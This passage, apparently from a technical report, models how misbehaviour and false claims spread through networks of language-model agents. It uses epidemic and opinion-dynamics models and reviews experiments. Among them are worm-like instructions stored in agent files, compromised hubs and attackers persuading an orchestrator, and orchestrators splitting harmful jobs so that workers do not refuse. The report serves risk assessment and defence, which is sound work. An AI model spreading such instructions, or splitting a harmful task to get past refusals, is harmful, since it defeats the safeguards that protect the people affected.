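In this model, every outbreak in a finite network eventually dies out by chance, so the practical question is how long that takes. *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley) proves that when β/δ is below 1/λ, an outbreak ends quickly, in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. An outbreak can also end quickly above this threshold, for example in a large star where β/δ is a few times 1/λ. A value slightly above the threshold is therefore only weak evidence that misbehaviour will persist in this model, though a value below it is good evidence that misbehaviour will die out soon.

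λ also depends on the direction of the arrows. If a hub writes to 100 outer agents but never reads from them, λ is 0, because an outer agent can't convert the hub or, through it, any other agent. A compromised hub could still convert all 100 in one step, so a low λ rules out sustained growth but not a single large burst.

In the design diagram for the company with the shared notes file, λ is 1.73, which comes entirely from the planner and its three subagents. Adding the file raises λ to 2.28 and lowers the threshold from 0.58 to 0.44, assuming the file picks up and loses harmful text at the same rates as an agent. If the company then stops the support agent from writing to the file, λ falls only to 2.11. That drop reflects little of the change's value, which is mostly that customers' emails can no longer reach the planner's team.

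Real links also differ in strength, so the assessor can replace each 1 in the matrix with that link's measured conversion rate. Misbehaviour grows if the new matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds δ.

### When each link gets one chance

The model above suits agents that run for a long time and can be converted again after recovering. Often, though, an agent reads a message once, decides what to do and doesn't return to it. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analysed a better model for this case in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*. Each newly converted node tries once to convert each of its neighbours, with a fixed probability p of success each time, and then makes no further attempts.

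In a star of 11 agents with a transmission probability of 0.3, a compromised hub makes ten attempts and converts 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 others on average. A compromised outer agent has to convert the hub first, and the hub then makes nine attempts, so the average is 0.3 × (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.11. In 70 per cent of cases, though, the outer agent converts nobody, and in the other 30 per cent it converts the hub, which then converts 2.7 more on average.

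How much worse the hub is depends on the transmission probability:

| Transmission probability | Converted by a compromised hub | Converted by a compromised outer agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.11 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 8.19 | 1.1 |

If agents are easy to convert, an outer agent will probably convert the hub, so where the attack starts hardly matters. Protecting the hub matters much more when agents are hard to convert. An experiment with a very strong attack may therefore find little difference between compromising the hub and compromising an outer agent, even if a weaker attack would show a large difference in the same network.

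Thresholds are less useful in this model. For the 11-agent star, λ is 3.16 and pλ is 0.95, just below the critical value of 1. Draief and colleagues' general bound then limits the expected number of misaligned agents to about 65, which is no help in a network of 11. Rings and stars don't have a sharp threshold here. In a large ring with p at 0.6, pλ is 1.2, but the spread in each direction stops at the first failure, so one misaligned agent leads to only 3 more on average. A large fully connected network does have a threshold. If each misaligned agent would directly convert 3 others on average at the start, about 94 per cent of outbreaks grow large, and those reach about 94 per cent of agents. For a small network, calculating the expected number of misaligned agents directly is easier and safer than relying on λ.

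### Recovery rates can decide the forecast

Researchers have measured transmission between agents far more often than recovery, so many forecasts rely on a guessed recovery rate. *AgentWorm* includes a projection in which each agent has five active connections and operators clear 5 per cent of compromised agents per round of interaction. The resulting R is between 21 and 32, and the attack settles with at least 95 per cent of agents compromised. The paper also considers operators who clear half of the compromised agents per round. The attack is just as infectious in this case, but the same formulas give an R of about 1.6 to 2.4, with roughly 36 to 58 per cent of agents compromised. The R of 21 to 32 therefore depends on an assumption about how often operators step in and is not a measured property of the agents.

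Wu and colleagues propose a version of the model for agents that hand work to one another. If all agents are alike, R is d × q, where d is the number of agents that a misaligned agent hands work to before it recovers or somebody stops it, and q is the chance that each recipient continues the misbehaviour. If agents run on different models, each pair of models has its own value of d × q, and R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these values.

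In the mind-virus experiments, newly compromised agents passed the instruction on in about half of their meetings with sound agents, averaged over the files in which they had stored it. At that rate, an agent that meets more than two new agents before somebody cleans it up would have an R above 1. If agents could not store the instruction in SOUL.md, the rate would be 17 per cent, and an agent would need about six meetings for R to exceed 1. The experimental set-up favoured the attack, so an assessor should measure q again with the agents' real tasks and instructions.

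R describes how misbehaviour spreads after it starts, not how often it starts. If each decision independently has a chance p of starting misbehaviour, the chance of at least one start in M decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^M. When p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one start in 10,000 decisions is 63 per cent. Small safety tests can't rule out rates this low. Wu and colleagues point out that 20 runs without harm are compatible with a true rate of almost 14 per cent. Making individual agents less likely to start misbehaving would reduce the number of outbreaks, but each outbreak could still grow just as large.

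### Three attempts to apply the models to language-model agents

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured an influence matrix for three agents running on DeepSeek models. Each agent could use five styles of reasoning, such as working step by step, and the agents judged one another's answers. When an answer won, its author became more likely to use that style again. Liu let one agent judge another for 20 rounds and recorded how much the second agent's mix of styles changed. The six values were between 0.14 and 0.30, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue was 1.39.

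Liu treats a value well above 1 as a sign that a preference will cascade through a fully connected network. But the matrix includes a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, so, as Liu acknowledges, any positive influence between agents gives a value above 1. This is like an epidemic in which nobody ever recovers, so even the weakest transmission leads to growth. Only the excess over 1, which is 0.39, is informative. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, which have no preference to pass on, the value was still about 1.19, so roughly half of the excess appears without any real influence.

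The results for individual links are no clearer. Neither of the two comparisons found a statistically significant difference between real judges and coin flips, and in one of them the coin flips moved agents' styles slightly more. In Liu's fully connected network, a measure of style variety fell by only 0.9 to 1.6 per cent. The study is useful mainly as an example of a control that every such measurement needs. It is not evidence that misalignment cascades, because preferring step-by-step reasoning does not break any rule.

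Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, modelled a false claim that agents can receive, adopt, reject or later correct. In their model, adding links increases spread if each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, because R is then proportional to λ. If each sender instead divides a limited amount of exposure among its recipients, R is the same for every network shape in which all agents are equally easy to convince. A shared file is closer to the first case, because one entry reaches every reader, however many there are. An agent that has to write to each peer separately and can send only a limited number of messages is closer to the second.

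Even in the second case, the network's shape affects the size of an outbreak. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with an R of 1.2 in networks with different numbers of links. Between 16 and 28 per cent of the outbreaks reached at least seven agents, depending on the network.

More links can also make agents more accurate. If each agent is right 65 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 per cent of the time. When exposure per link was fixed and agents had a one-in-three chance of adopting the claim, R was 0.64 at 16 links per agent and 1.2 at 30, and the share of large outbreaks rose from about 5 to 20 per cent. With a two-in-three chance, every network with enough links for 90 per cent accuracy had an R above 1. Agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so real networks would probably gain less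 accuracy from extra links.

Niu and colleagues also ran six agents on grok-4.3 and planted a false claim with one of them. That agent converted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others when it had two, four and five links, which is one third of its neighbours each time. The design fixed this fraction in advance, because each agent could see how reliable the false report and its own source were, and two of the six had a source less reliable than the report. The model followed the higher figure in all 420 decisions. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, so it shows that more links mean more exposures but doesn't measure how easily agents adopt false claims on their own.

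The third attempt is the September 2026 epidemic account by Wu and colleagues. Their test, RogueHandoff-20, in which agents inherited another agent's unfinished harmful work, gives an estimate of q for a single handover. It doesn't measure how many handovers an agent makes or how quickly agents recover, so it isn't enough to calculate R.

The test also shows that q depends heavily on what an agent receives. Wu and colleagues cut the inherited history to about a quarter, a half and three quarters of its length. DeepSeek V4 Flash caused harm in 85 per cent of scenarios with the full history, which ended in a harmful action ready to run, and in none with the shortened histories. With a GLM model, shortened histories led to harm in six of the 22 cases that ended in a complete command and in none of the 38 that ended in ordinary text or reasoning. A single transmission probability for each link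 would average over these different messages.

### Repeated exposures are not independent

Both epidemic models assume that every exposure has the same chance of converting an agent, however many came before. If one exposure converts an agent with probability p, then m exposures convert it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Measurements on language models often don't fit this rule.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small open model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post after some of the accounts it followed had shared it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the model shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. If each exposure had an independent effect, the first result would imply that the model shares the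 post at most about 10 per cent of the time after 20 exposures. The proportion of accounts that had shared the post was 20 per cent in both cases, so it can't explain the difference either.

An agent that followed 20 accounts became more likely than not to share once about 30 per cent of them had. An agent that followed 152 reached that point at 8 to 12 per cent, or about 12 to 18 accounts. A hub that reads many agents may therefore start to copy a small minority of them, although it needs more exposures in total than an agent with few contacts.

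*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found a similar pattern with forecasts of the next day's temperature. As more peers endorsed a forecast, an agent's chance of accepting it followed an S-curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. For a plausible forecast, the chance passed 50 per cent with 3 expert peers, but only with more than 9 unreliable ones.

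Reinforcement can reverse a forecast based on λ. Banerjee and Moghaddas placed 30 agents in two kinds of network with the same average number of links. In the clustered networks, an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, while in the others the links were close to random. Every agent in the clustered network had the same number of links, which gives the lowest possible λ for that average. By the epidemic threshold, it should have been at least as safe, but beliefs reached 67 per cent of its agents and only 43 per cent of those in the random networks. An agent in a cluster hears the same claim from several neighbours at about the same time, which is necessary to pass the steep part of the curve.

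Cheating may work differently, since a single accepted cheat had most of the effect in Vaid's planted records. A model that gives each exposure one chance to spread the behaviour may therefore be a fair approximation for cheating, but it could be badly wrong for an opinion or a doubtful claim. The assessor can find out which case applies by testing agents with zero, one, two and more misaligned peers, keeping the total number of peers realistic.

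These experiments used small, older language models, and sharing a post or believing a weather forecast is not misbehaviour. The results are better evidence that the standard models of spread can fail than of how current agents respond to a harmful request.

### Changing text and incomplete recovery

Agents reword what they pass on, as happened in the mind-virus chain, whereas a computer virus usually stays the same as it spreads. A transmission probability measured at the first link may therefore be too high or too low at the fifth. A forecast of harm should use the share of agents that carry out the forbidden act, not the share that pass on some version of the text.

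Recovery is also hard to define, because in the epidemic account by Wu and colleagues, a recovered agent may have corrected itself, or somebody may have isolated or reset it. A reset agent is no harder to convert than before, and an instruction left in its files may convert it again without new exposure to a peer. Counting every reset as a recovery would overestimate the recovery rate δ and make the forecast too optimistic.

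An agent that does nothing hasn't necessarily recovered. When DeepSeek V4 Flash caused no harm with the shortened histories, it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 of 60 runs and left the task unresolved in the other 38. It might have caused harm with more time or a further instruction.

The standard model also assumes that an agent's chance of recovering does not depend on its neighbours. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents rarely gave up a belief while most of their peers held it. The researchers added committed agents until the whole population agreed, then removed that pressure. As in the opinion experiments, the population usually kept the belief, even when it was implausible. From a recovery rate measured on agents working alone, we would have expected the belief to fade.

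### Simulating the network

An assessor can avoid several of these problems by simulating the network with measured responses. Baumann and Starnini asked their model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts that had shared it. They then ran simulations of 1,000 agents, replacing each call to the model with a random draw at the measured probability. The results closely matched simulations that used the real model, including the number of starting agents needed for a post to reach half of the network. When they instead used one average response for all agents, regardless of how many contacts each had, the forecast was wrong, especially in networks with hubs. For three of the four posts, it underestimated how many starting agents the post needed to take off.

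This worked well partly because the simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. Deployed agents have files, tasks and long histories, and an assessor can't measure every combination of these. But the assessor can test the few that matter most, such as how the hub responds to one or several misaligned outer agents, and run the simulation with a range of values for everything else.

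An estimate of spread should give a range of outcomes as well as an average, because transmission can be very uneven. In one population of agents studied in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43 per cent of the agents infected by the middle of the run infected no others, even though they had about 20 time steps left to do so. The top 20 per cent of spreaders accounted for 62 per cent of all infections, and the three largest infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly. Most incidents in a network like this would die out on their own, so several harmless ones are weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

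## What a compromised hub does compared with a compromised outer agent

In the epidemic models, a compromised hub converts more agents than a compromised outer agent does, and the difference is largest when agents are hard to convert. The OpenAI incident could not show whether this holds for real agents. Experiments can test it by placing one attacker at different positions in a network in turn.

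### How an agent mixes its own view with its peers'

To predict what such an attacker can achieve, *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) uses the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which comes from research on how people in a group revise their opinions. In an epidemic model an agent is either sound or misaligned, but in this model its view can lie anywhere in between. For a question with one right and one wrong answer, the view can be the probability the agent assigns to the wrong answer.

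In each round, agent i mixes its starting view s_i, its current view b_i(t) and the current views of its peers:

b_i(t+1) = γs_i + (1 − γ)α b_i(t) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

An agent's stubbornness, γ, is how strongly it holds to its starting view. Its peer-resistance, α, is how much of the remaining weight it gives to its current view. The trust weight w_ij is the share of attention agent i gives to peer j, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

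Suppose stubbornness is 0.2 and peer-resistance is 0.5. The starting view counts for 0.2 of the new view, the current view for 0.4 and the peers for 0.4. If the agent starts at 0, certain of the right answer, and all its peers stay at 1, it moves to 0.4 after one round, 0.56 after two and 0.62 after three. It settles at 0.667 rather than 1 because its starting view pulls it back in every round.

That final figure is the agent's susceptibility, the share of its final view that comes from its peers:

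ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α] = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667

Stubbornness and peer-resistance both lower an agent's susceptibility, but peer-resistance does so only if the agent has some stubbornness. If stubbornness (γ) is 0, susceptibility (ψ) is 1 whatever the level of peer-resistance (α), so peer-resistance delays the change without preventing it.

### The attacker's share of the final average

The attacker in this model never changes its view. Once everyone else has settled, the average view of all N agents is a weighted average of their starting views, and the attacker's share r is the weight on its own. If every sound agent has the same susceptibility, and w is the trust weight of the attacker among the agents that read from it and others, then:

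- For an attacker at the hub of a star, r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N.
- For an attacker in a fully connected network, r = 1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N[1 − (1 − w)ψ]).
- For an attacker at an outer agent of a star, r = 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N[1 − (1 − w)ψ²]).

The 1/N in each formula represents the attacker's own view. The rest of each formula is easiest to follow through an example with six agents and a susceptibility of 0.667, where each agent divides its attention equally among its peers. An agent with five peers then gives each a weight of 0.2.

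If the attacker is the hub, the five outer agents read only the attacker, so 0.667 of each one's final view comes from it. The attacker's share of the average view across all six agents, including itself, is (1 + 5 × 0.667) / 6 = 0.72.

In a fully connected network, a sound agent gives 0.2 of its attention to the attacker and 0.8 to sound peers, but the attacker has influenced those peers too. If x is the attacker's share of each sound agent's final view, then x = 0.667 × (0.2 + 0.8x), so x = 0.286. The attacker's share of the average view across all six agents is (1 + 5 × 0.286) / 6 = 0.40.

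A compromised outer agent can influence the other outer agents only through the hub, because they read only the hub. Its share of the hub's final view is h = 0.667 × (0.2 + 0.8y), and its share of each other outer agent's view is y = 0.667h. Solving the two equations gives h = 0.207 and y = 0.138, so its share of the six agents' average view is (1 + 0.207 + 4 × 0.138) / 6 = 0.29.

Counting the attacker's own view in the average understates the difference between a compromised hub and a compromised outer agent. Without it, an attacker at the hub accounts for 0.67 of the other agents' average view, more than four times the 0.15 for an attacker in an outer position.

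Abedini and colleagues prove that the hub gives the largest share and the outer position the smallest, as long as the susceptibility ψ is between 0 and 1. Position matters less as ψ rises. If we lower ψ to 0.333 in the example, a compromised hub moves the other agents about ten times as much as a compromised outer agent does. At 0.9, it moves them only about twice as much. At 1, a single attacker eventually converts everyone from any position, but does so faster from the hub. The epidemic calculation for a star showed the same pattern, although the two models make very different assumptions about how agents change their minds.

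### Why only the hub's share survives in a large network

Now suppose the network grows while agents go on dividing their attention equally.

| Attacker's position | Share with 6 agents | Share with 101 agents | Limit for very large networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.667 |
| Fully connected network | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Outer agent of a star | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0 |

In a fully connected network of 101 agents, an attacker is one of 100 peers and gets 1 per cent of each other agent's attention. In a star of the same size, a compromised outer agent also gets 1 per cent of the hub's attention. A compromised hub gets all of each outer agent's attention, because the hub is their only source however many outer agents there are.

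The two zeros hold only if readers divide their attention equally among the agents they read. An attacker that always gets 20 per cent of its readers' attention, perhaps because it writes more or sounds more certain, keeps a share of 0.29 in a very large fully connected network and 0.14 as an outer agent in a very large star.

Abedini and colleagues also calculate when the attacker's share exceeds one half, and so outweighs all the sound agents combined. With six agents, a compromised hub needs only a susceptibility above 0.4. At our susceptibility of 0.667, an attacker in a fully connected network needs more than a third of every agent's attention, and an outer attacker needs more than 71 per cent of the hub's. In a very large star, an outer attacker cannot reach one half at this susceptibility, because even if the hub listened to nobody else, the attacker's share would be 0.667 × 0.667,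 or 0.44.

### Testing the prediction on six models

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of six agents for ten rounds on 100 questions from each of two sets. The CommonsenseQA questions are about everyday situations, and the ToolBench questions are about which software tool suits a request. The researchers turned ToolBench into a multiple-choice test, so agents picked one of five options in both sets. They gave the attacker a random wrong answer and told it to defend that answer persuasively. In every round, each agent reported how likely it thought each option was.

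The Friedkin-Johnsen model described the agents' reported views well, even though the agents did no arithmetic with trust weights. It accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model and the question set. When the researchers fitted it to the data through round seven and used it to predict the last three rounds, it accounted for 77 to 97 per cent. This test is easier than it sounds, because views usually settled within ten rounds and settled views are easy to predict.

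The average attack success rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.24 with the attacker at an outer agent, and 0.33 in a fully connected network.

The attack success rate here measures how often a sound agent went from the right answer at the start to a wrong one at the end, using only questions that every sound agent answered correctly by the last round when there was no attacker. Unlike the attacker's share, it leaves out the attacker and counts switches, however large or small the change of view behind them. In the worked example, with sound agents that start certain of the right answer, a compromised hub would push all five past one half, for a success rate of 1. An attacker in either of the other positions would push none of them past one half, for a success rate of 0. The test therefore supports the predicted order of the three positions, but the closeness of 0.65 to 0.72 is a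 coincidence.

The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Attacker at the hub | Fully connected | Attacker at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

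The hub was the most damaging position for all six models. For Ministral, the smallest, it was only 1.4 times as damaging as an outer position, because the attack mostly worked from any position. For GPT-5 mini, it was nearly 14 times as damaging. Testing GPT-5 mini only with an outer attacker would make it seem very hard to mislead and would greatly understate the damage from a compromised hub.

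The success rates also depended heavily on the instructions given to the sound agents. In half of the conditions, the researchers told these agents to be very agreeable and to change their views in most rounds, and the success rates were 0.80 for the hub position, 0.38 for the fully connected position and 0.31 for the outer position. With moderately agreeable agents, the rates were 0.51, 0.27 and 0.17. These lower rates are probably a better guide to ordinary deployments, although a worker agent told to defer to an orchestrator may be closer to the very agreeable agents.

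In the theoretical model, making agents more susceptible always helps the attacker, but in fully connected networks, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B were misled less often when they were very agreeable. On CommonsenseQA, very agreeable GPT-OSS agents almost always gave in to a compromised hub (0.99) but almost never to the same attacker in a fully connected network (0.02 to 0.05). A likely explanation is that each sound agent in the fully connected network saw four peers with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and agreeable agents went along with the four. The outer agents around a compromised hub also start out agreeing with one another, but they can't see that they agree. Agents that follow a majority this strongly don't take a simple weighted average, as the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues also found.

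An outer attacker can still succeed if it persuades the hub. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, the user wanted to send a text message, and all five uncompromised agents chose a tool called SMS_v2. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The hub accepted this after one round, the other four followed in the next, and all five kept the wrong answer to the end. The agents saw only the tools' names and had no descriptions to check the claim against.

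As with other false claims, these success rates probably overstate how many agents would carry out a forbidden act.

### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

A star is an extreme case, since most networks have several hubs and include agents with more than one source. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that meet in pairs and try to say the same one of two words. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers used a table of how likely a model is to say each word given each possible memory, rather than running a live model for every choice. Earlier work had extracted these probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

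Each population began in full agreement on one word. Passaro and colleagues then replaced some agents with committed agents that always said the other word, and looked for the critical fraction, the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. They tested 11 pairs of words, with each word in a pair taking a turn as the starting convention. In the most uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 links, and about half had 4 or 5. In the nearly even network, more than four fifths of agents had 4 or 5 links.

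| Where the committed agents were | Median critical fraction, most uneven network | Median critical fraction, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with the most links | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the most uneven network, it typically took 260 committed agents at the hubs to overturn a convention, compared with 1,600 at random positions and about 3,500 at the edge. The mean share needed at the hubs was 9 per cent, much higher than the median, because some conventions were hard to overturn from any position.

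Most of this advantage seems to come from how often hubs take part in meetings. Each link has two ends, and the agents with 36 or more links made up 2.5 per cent of the most uneven network but had about 16 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents would have about the same share, and the 35 per cent with the fewest links would have about 17 per cent. These figures are rough because the medians cover many different conditions, but they suggest that the population tipped when committed agents took part in about the same share of meetings, wherever they were in the network. The share of what agents read that comes from a suspect group may therefore be a better warning sign for an assessor than the group's size.

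Committed agents at the hubs were at least as effective as those in random positions in every condition, but for some conventions the position hardly mattered. This was mainly true of Llama. For six of the nine pairs in which Llama's less favoured word could hold as a convention, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn it. In 15 other conditions, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In 27 conditions, by contrast, at least 95 per cent of agents had to be committed to overturn the convention.

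A network with hubs isn't especially easy to overturn if the attacker can't choose which agents to compromise. The table gives the median critical fraction for random placement when the established word is the one a fully connected population would choose by itself.

| Model | Every agent has 4 links | Most uneven network | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
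| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the network without hubs was the easiest to overturn. For Llama it was the hardest, and QwQ showed no consistent trend. Some of the difference may come from extra links and not from the hubs, because agents in the most uneven network had 8.6 links on average, more than twice as many as in the network with 4 links each.

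Passaro and colleagues gave their agents no evidence or instructions favoring either word, so the critical fractions apply at most to cases where agents have little reason to resist.

### Planted errors in working systems

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues tested CrewAI and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks for building agents. They planted an error either in the hub, the agent that manages the others, or in one of the workers. From the hub, the error spread to 100 per cent of the system in both frameworks. From a worker, it reached 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph.

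These systems had only four agents, so an error that never spread beyond the worker that received it should still give a rate of 25 per cent. The reported rates are lower, so they either leave out that worker or include many runs in which it produced nothing that relied on the error. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it, so a worker that is never called can't spread an error. The ratios of about 6 and 10 between hub and worker are good evidence that the supervisor kept most errors planted in workers from spreading, but they are a less reliable measure of how much more contagious a hub is.

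A further experiment shows that the spread of a false claim depends heavily on details that a map of the network leaves out. Xie and colleagues slipped a false claim into the agents' messages, disguised as company policy or as an urgent security fix, and checked whether it ended up in the finished work. LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars, but the claim ended up in the finished work in 98 to 100 per cent of tasks in LangGraph and 32 to 52 per cent in CrewAI. The chains and fully connected systems were between 77 and 100 per cent, so CrewAI was the safest of the six frameworks and LangGraph was among the least safe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the frameworks differ in how they route messages and reuse earlier text.

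Comparing network shapes with the error planted at the first agent was less informative, because the error spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks. The networks had only three or four agents, so the error did not have far to spread.

Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in groups of five agents and estimated the chance that an agent would repeat it after one exposure. The chance was 0.92 in a chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a fully connected network. In the fully connected network, where each agent had four sources, an agent was much less likely to pick up the codeword from any one of them. This fits the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which assumes that agents divide their attention among their sources. The network's extra links made up for the lower chance, and 98 per cent of its agents ended up repeating the codeword, compared with 92 per cent in the chain. An assessor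 who measures a transmission probability in a chain should not use it unchanged for a network in which agents read many peers.

### An early comparison of shapes

Much of the concern about star networks goes back to *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They put one attacker among six agents running on GPT-4o-mini and asked the group to judge 153 simple statements as true or false. Over ten rounds, the accuracy of the other agents fell from 95 to 67 per cent in the star, from 94 to 80 per cent in a fully connected network and from 93 to 84 per cent in a chain. *NetSafe* concluded that networks with more links are less safe.

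*NetSafe*'s own figures suggest that the attacker's position, rather than the number of links, explains why the star did worse. The fully connected network had the most links, but it did better than the star, a ring and a tree. The measures reported for the star match a hub with five outer agents that are also linked in a ring, not an ordinary star, and they place the attacker at the hub. The measures for the chain match an attacker at one end, which is nearly the least influential position. The experiment therefore varied both the shape of the network and whether the compromised agent was a hub or an outlying agent.

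The ranking did not hold on mathematics problems, where the fully connected network did best, with 86 per cent. All five shapes finished within three points of one another. Agents can check a calculation themselves, which is more reliable than trusting their peers.

Yu and colleagues also found that prejudice and harmful content hardly spread. When five of six agents in a fully connected network produced harmful text, the sixth, running on GPT-3.5, produced almost none. These models are long obsolete and the agents only had to write text, but the contrast supports the view that the spread of false claims is a poor guide to how forbidden behaviour spreads.

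### How a sound hub protects the outer agents

In most of the cases so far, the hub was the compromised agent. When an outer agent is compromised instead, an uncompromised hub may disagree with it and pass on less of its output.

In the six-agent example of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an outer attacker's share of each other outer agent's final view was 0.138. If the hub had no stubbornness, that share would roughly double to 0.286, the same as in a fully connected network. If the hub's stubbornness were 0.5, the share would fall to 0.054. The protection therefore comes from the hub having its own view, ideally one based on evidence that the outer agents can't change. But a stubborn hub resists correct information from the outer agents just as strongly, and if its starting view is wrong, it can mislead them much as an attacker would.

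A shared file or message board is the extreme case of a hub with no view of its own. It can reach as many agents as any other hub, but it passes on whatever its users write unless another program checks the entries.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested systems with a sound agent at the top. They made one agent in each of six systems produce subtle mistakes on tasks ranging from programming to translation. Performance fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchies, 10.5 per cent in groups where all agents talk to one another, and 23.7 per cent in chains. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same problem and can reject the bad one. In a chain, each agent usually gets only one version from the agent before it.

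In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, the faulty agent was always a debater or a problem-solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final answer. They therefore measured how well a sound hub copes with a faulty member, so their result doesn't contradict the experiments with compromised hubs, although it may seem to. The other studies also find stars relatively safe when the hub is sound and another member is faulty.

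The size of the difference is doubtful. One of the two chains and one of the two flat groups did only programming tasks, where mistakes did the most damage, while both hierarchies did all four kinds of task, so some of the gap between shapes may be due to the tasks. The systems also differed in their roles and number of agents, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The proposed explanation is still plausible, and one odd result supports it. In a hierarchy where two agents debate before a judge, deliberate mistakes sometimes improved the final answer, by up to 12 per cent. An obviously different answer may have given the judge more to compare.

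### When a hub hides the purpose of a task

A hub that isn't compromised can also weaken protection, because it decides how much of a job each worker sees. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. In their tests, a malicious user asked a system with no compromised agents to do something harmful, and the researchers recorded how often the system completed the task. The table shows results from two of their three settings, with agents running on GPT-4o.

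| Shape | Harmful tasks completed in a web browser | Harmful programs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 31% | 17.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% |
| Fully connected | 7% | 20.6% |

The star was the riskiest shape for browser tasks and the safest for programs. In the browser, a single agent completed 10 per cent of the harmful tasks. In the star, the orchestrator split the same requests into steps such as clicking a button or filling in a field, and a worker that sees only one step has no reason to refuse. In the fully connected network, every agent could see the whole request and agents refused far more often, but the network also completed fewer legitimate tasks than the other two networks. For programs, the chain was the riskiest, apparently because the agent at each stage saw only the previous stage's output.

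Hagag and colleagues say they can't yet explain the differences, and the choice of model mattered at least as much as how the agents were arranged. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful programs in any arrangement and at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks. But the mechanism they suggest would also help a compromised orchestrator, which could split up a harmful job on purpose. Workers that refuse harmful requests would then offer less protection than you'd expect from testing them individually, because none of them would see the whole request.

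### When a hub raises the risk and when it lowers it

Whether a star is safer than a fully connected network depends mainly on how likely the hub is to be the compromised agent. In the worked example, an attacker's share is 0.72 at the hub of a star, 0.29 at its edge and 0.40 in a fully connected network. If one of the six agents is compromised at random, there is a one-in-six chance that it is the hub, and the attacker's expected share in the star is 0.36, slightly less than in the fully connected network. The star becomes riskier only if the hub is the compromised agent more than 26 per cent of the time.

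The attack success rates from the six models lead to nearly the same conclusion. A randomly placed attacker would succeed 31 per cent of the time in the star and 33 per cent in the fully connected network. The two rates would be equal if the attacker were at the hub in about a fifth of cases. This fits Passaro and colleagues' finding that, for conventions, hubs were a serious weakness only if the attacker could choose them.

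The margin for error shrinks as the network grows. With 101 agents and equal attention, the star is riskier than the fully connected network once the compromised agent is the hub in more than about 1.8 per cent of cases, which is a little under twice the average agent's share. Many hubs will exceed that, since an attacker who knows the layout will aim for the hub, and an orchestrator that reads web pages or customers' emails may be the easiest agent to reach. The star also has a worse worst case, which expected values leave out. A compromised hub would account for two thirds of the final average among the 101 agents, while no single agent in the fully connected network could account for more than 3 per cent.

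A hub therefore lowers the risk when misbehaviour is most likely to start with an outer agent and the hub can detect the problem from its own evidence or by comparing several independent answers. It raises the risk when outsiders can reach it directly, when it forwards text without judging it, or when the outer agents have been told to defer to it and have no other source of information. In the company with the notes file, the planner reads no customer emails and hears from three workers, so it may well protect its team. The notes file can't protect the team because it stores whatever agents write to it.

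## Measuring how far a network's joint behaviour has diverged

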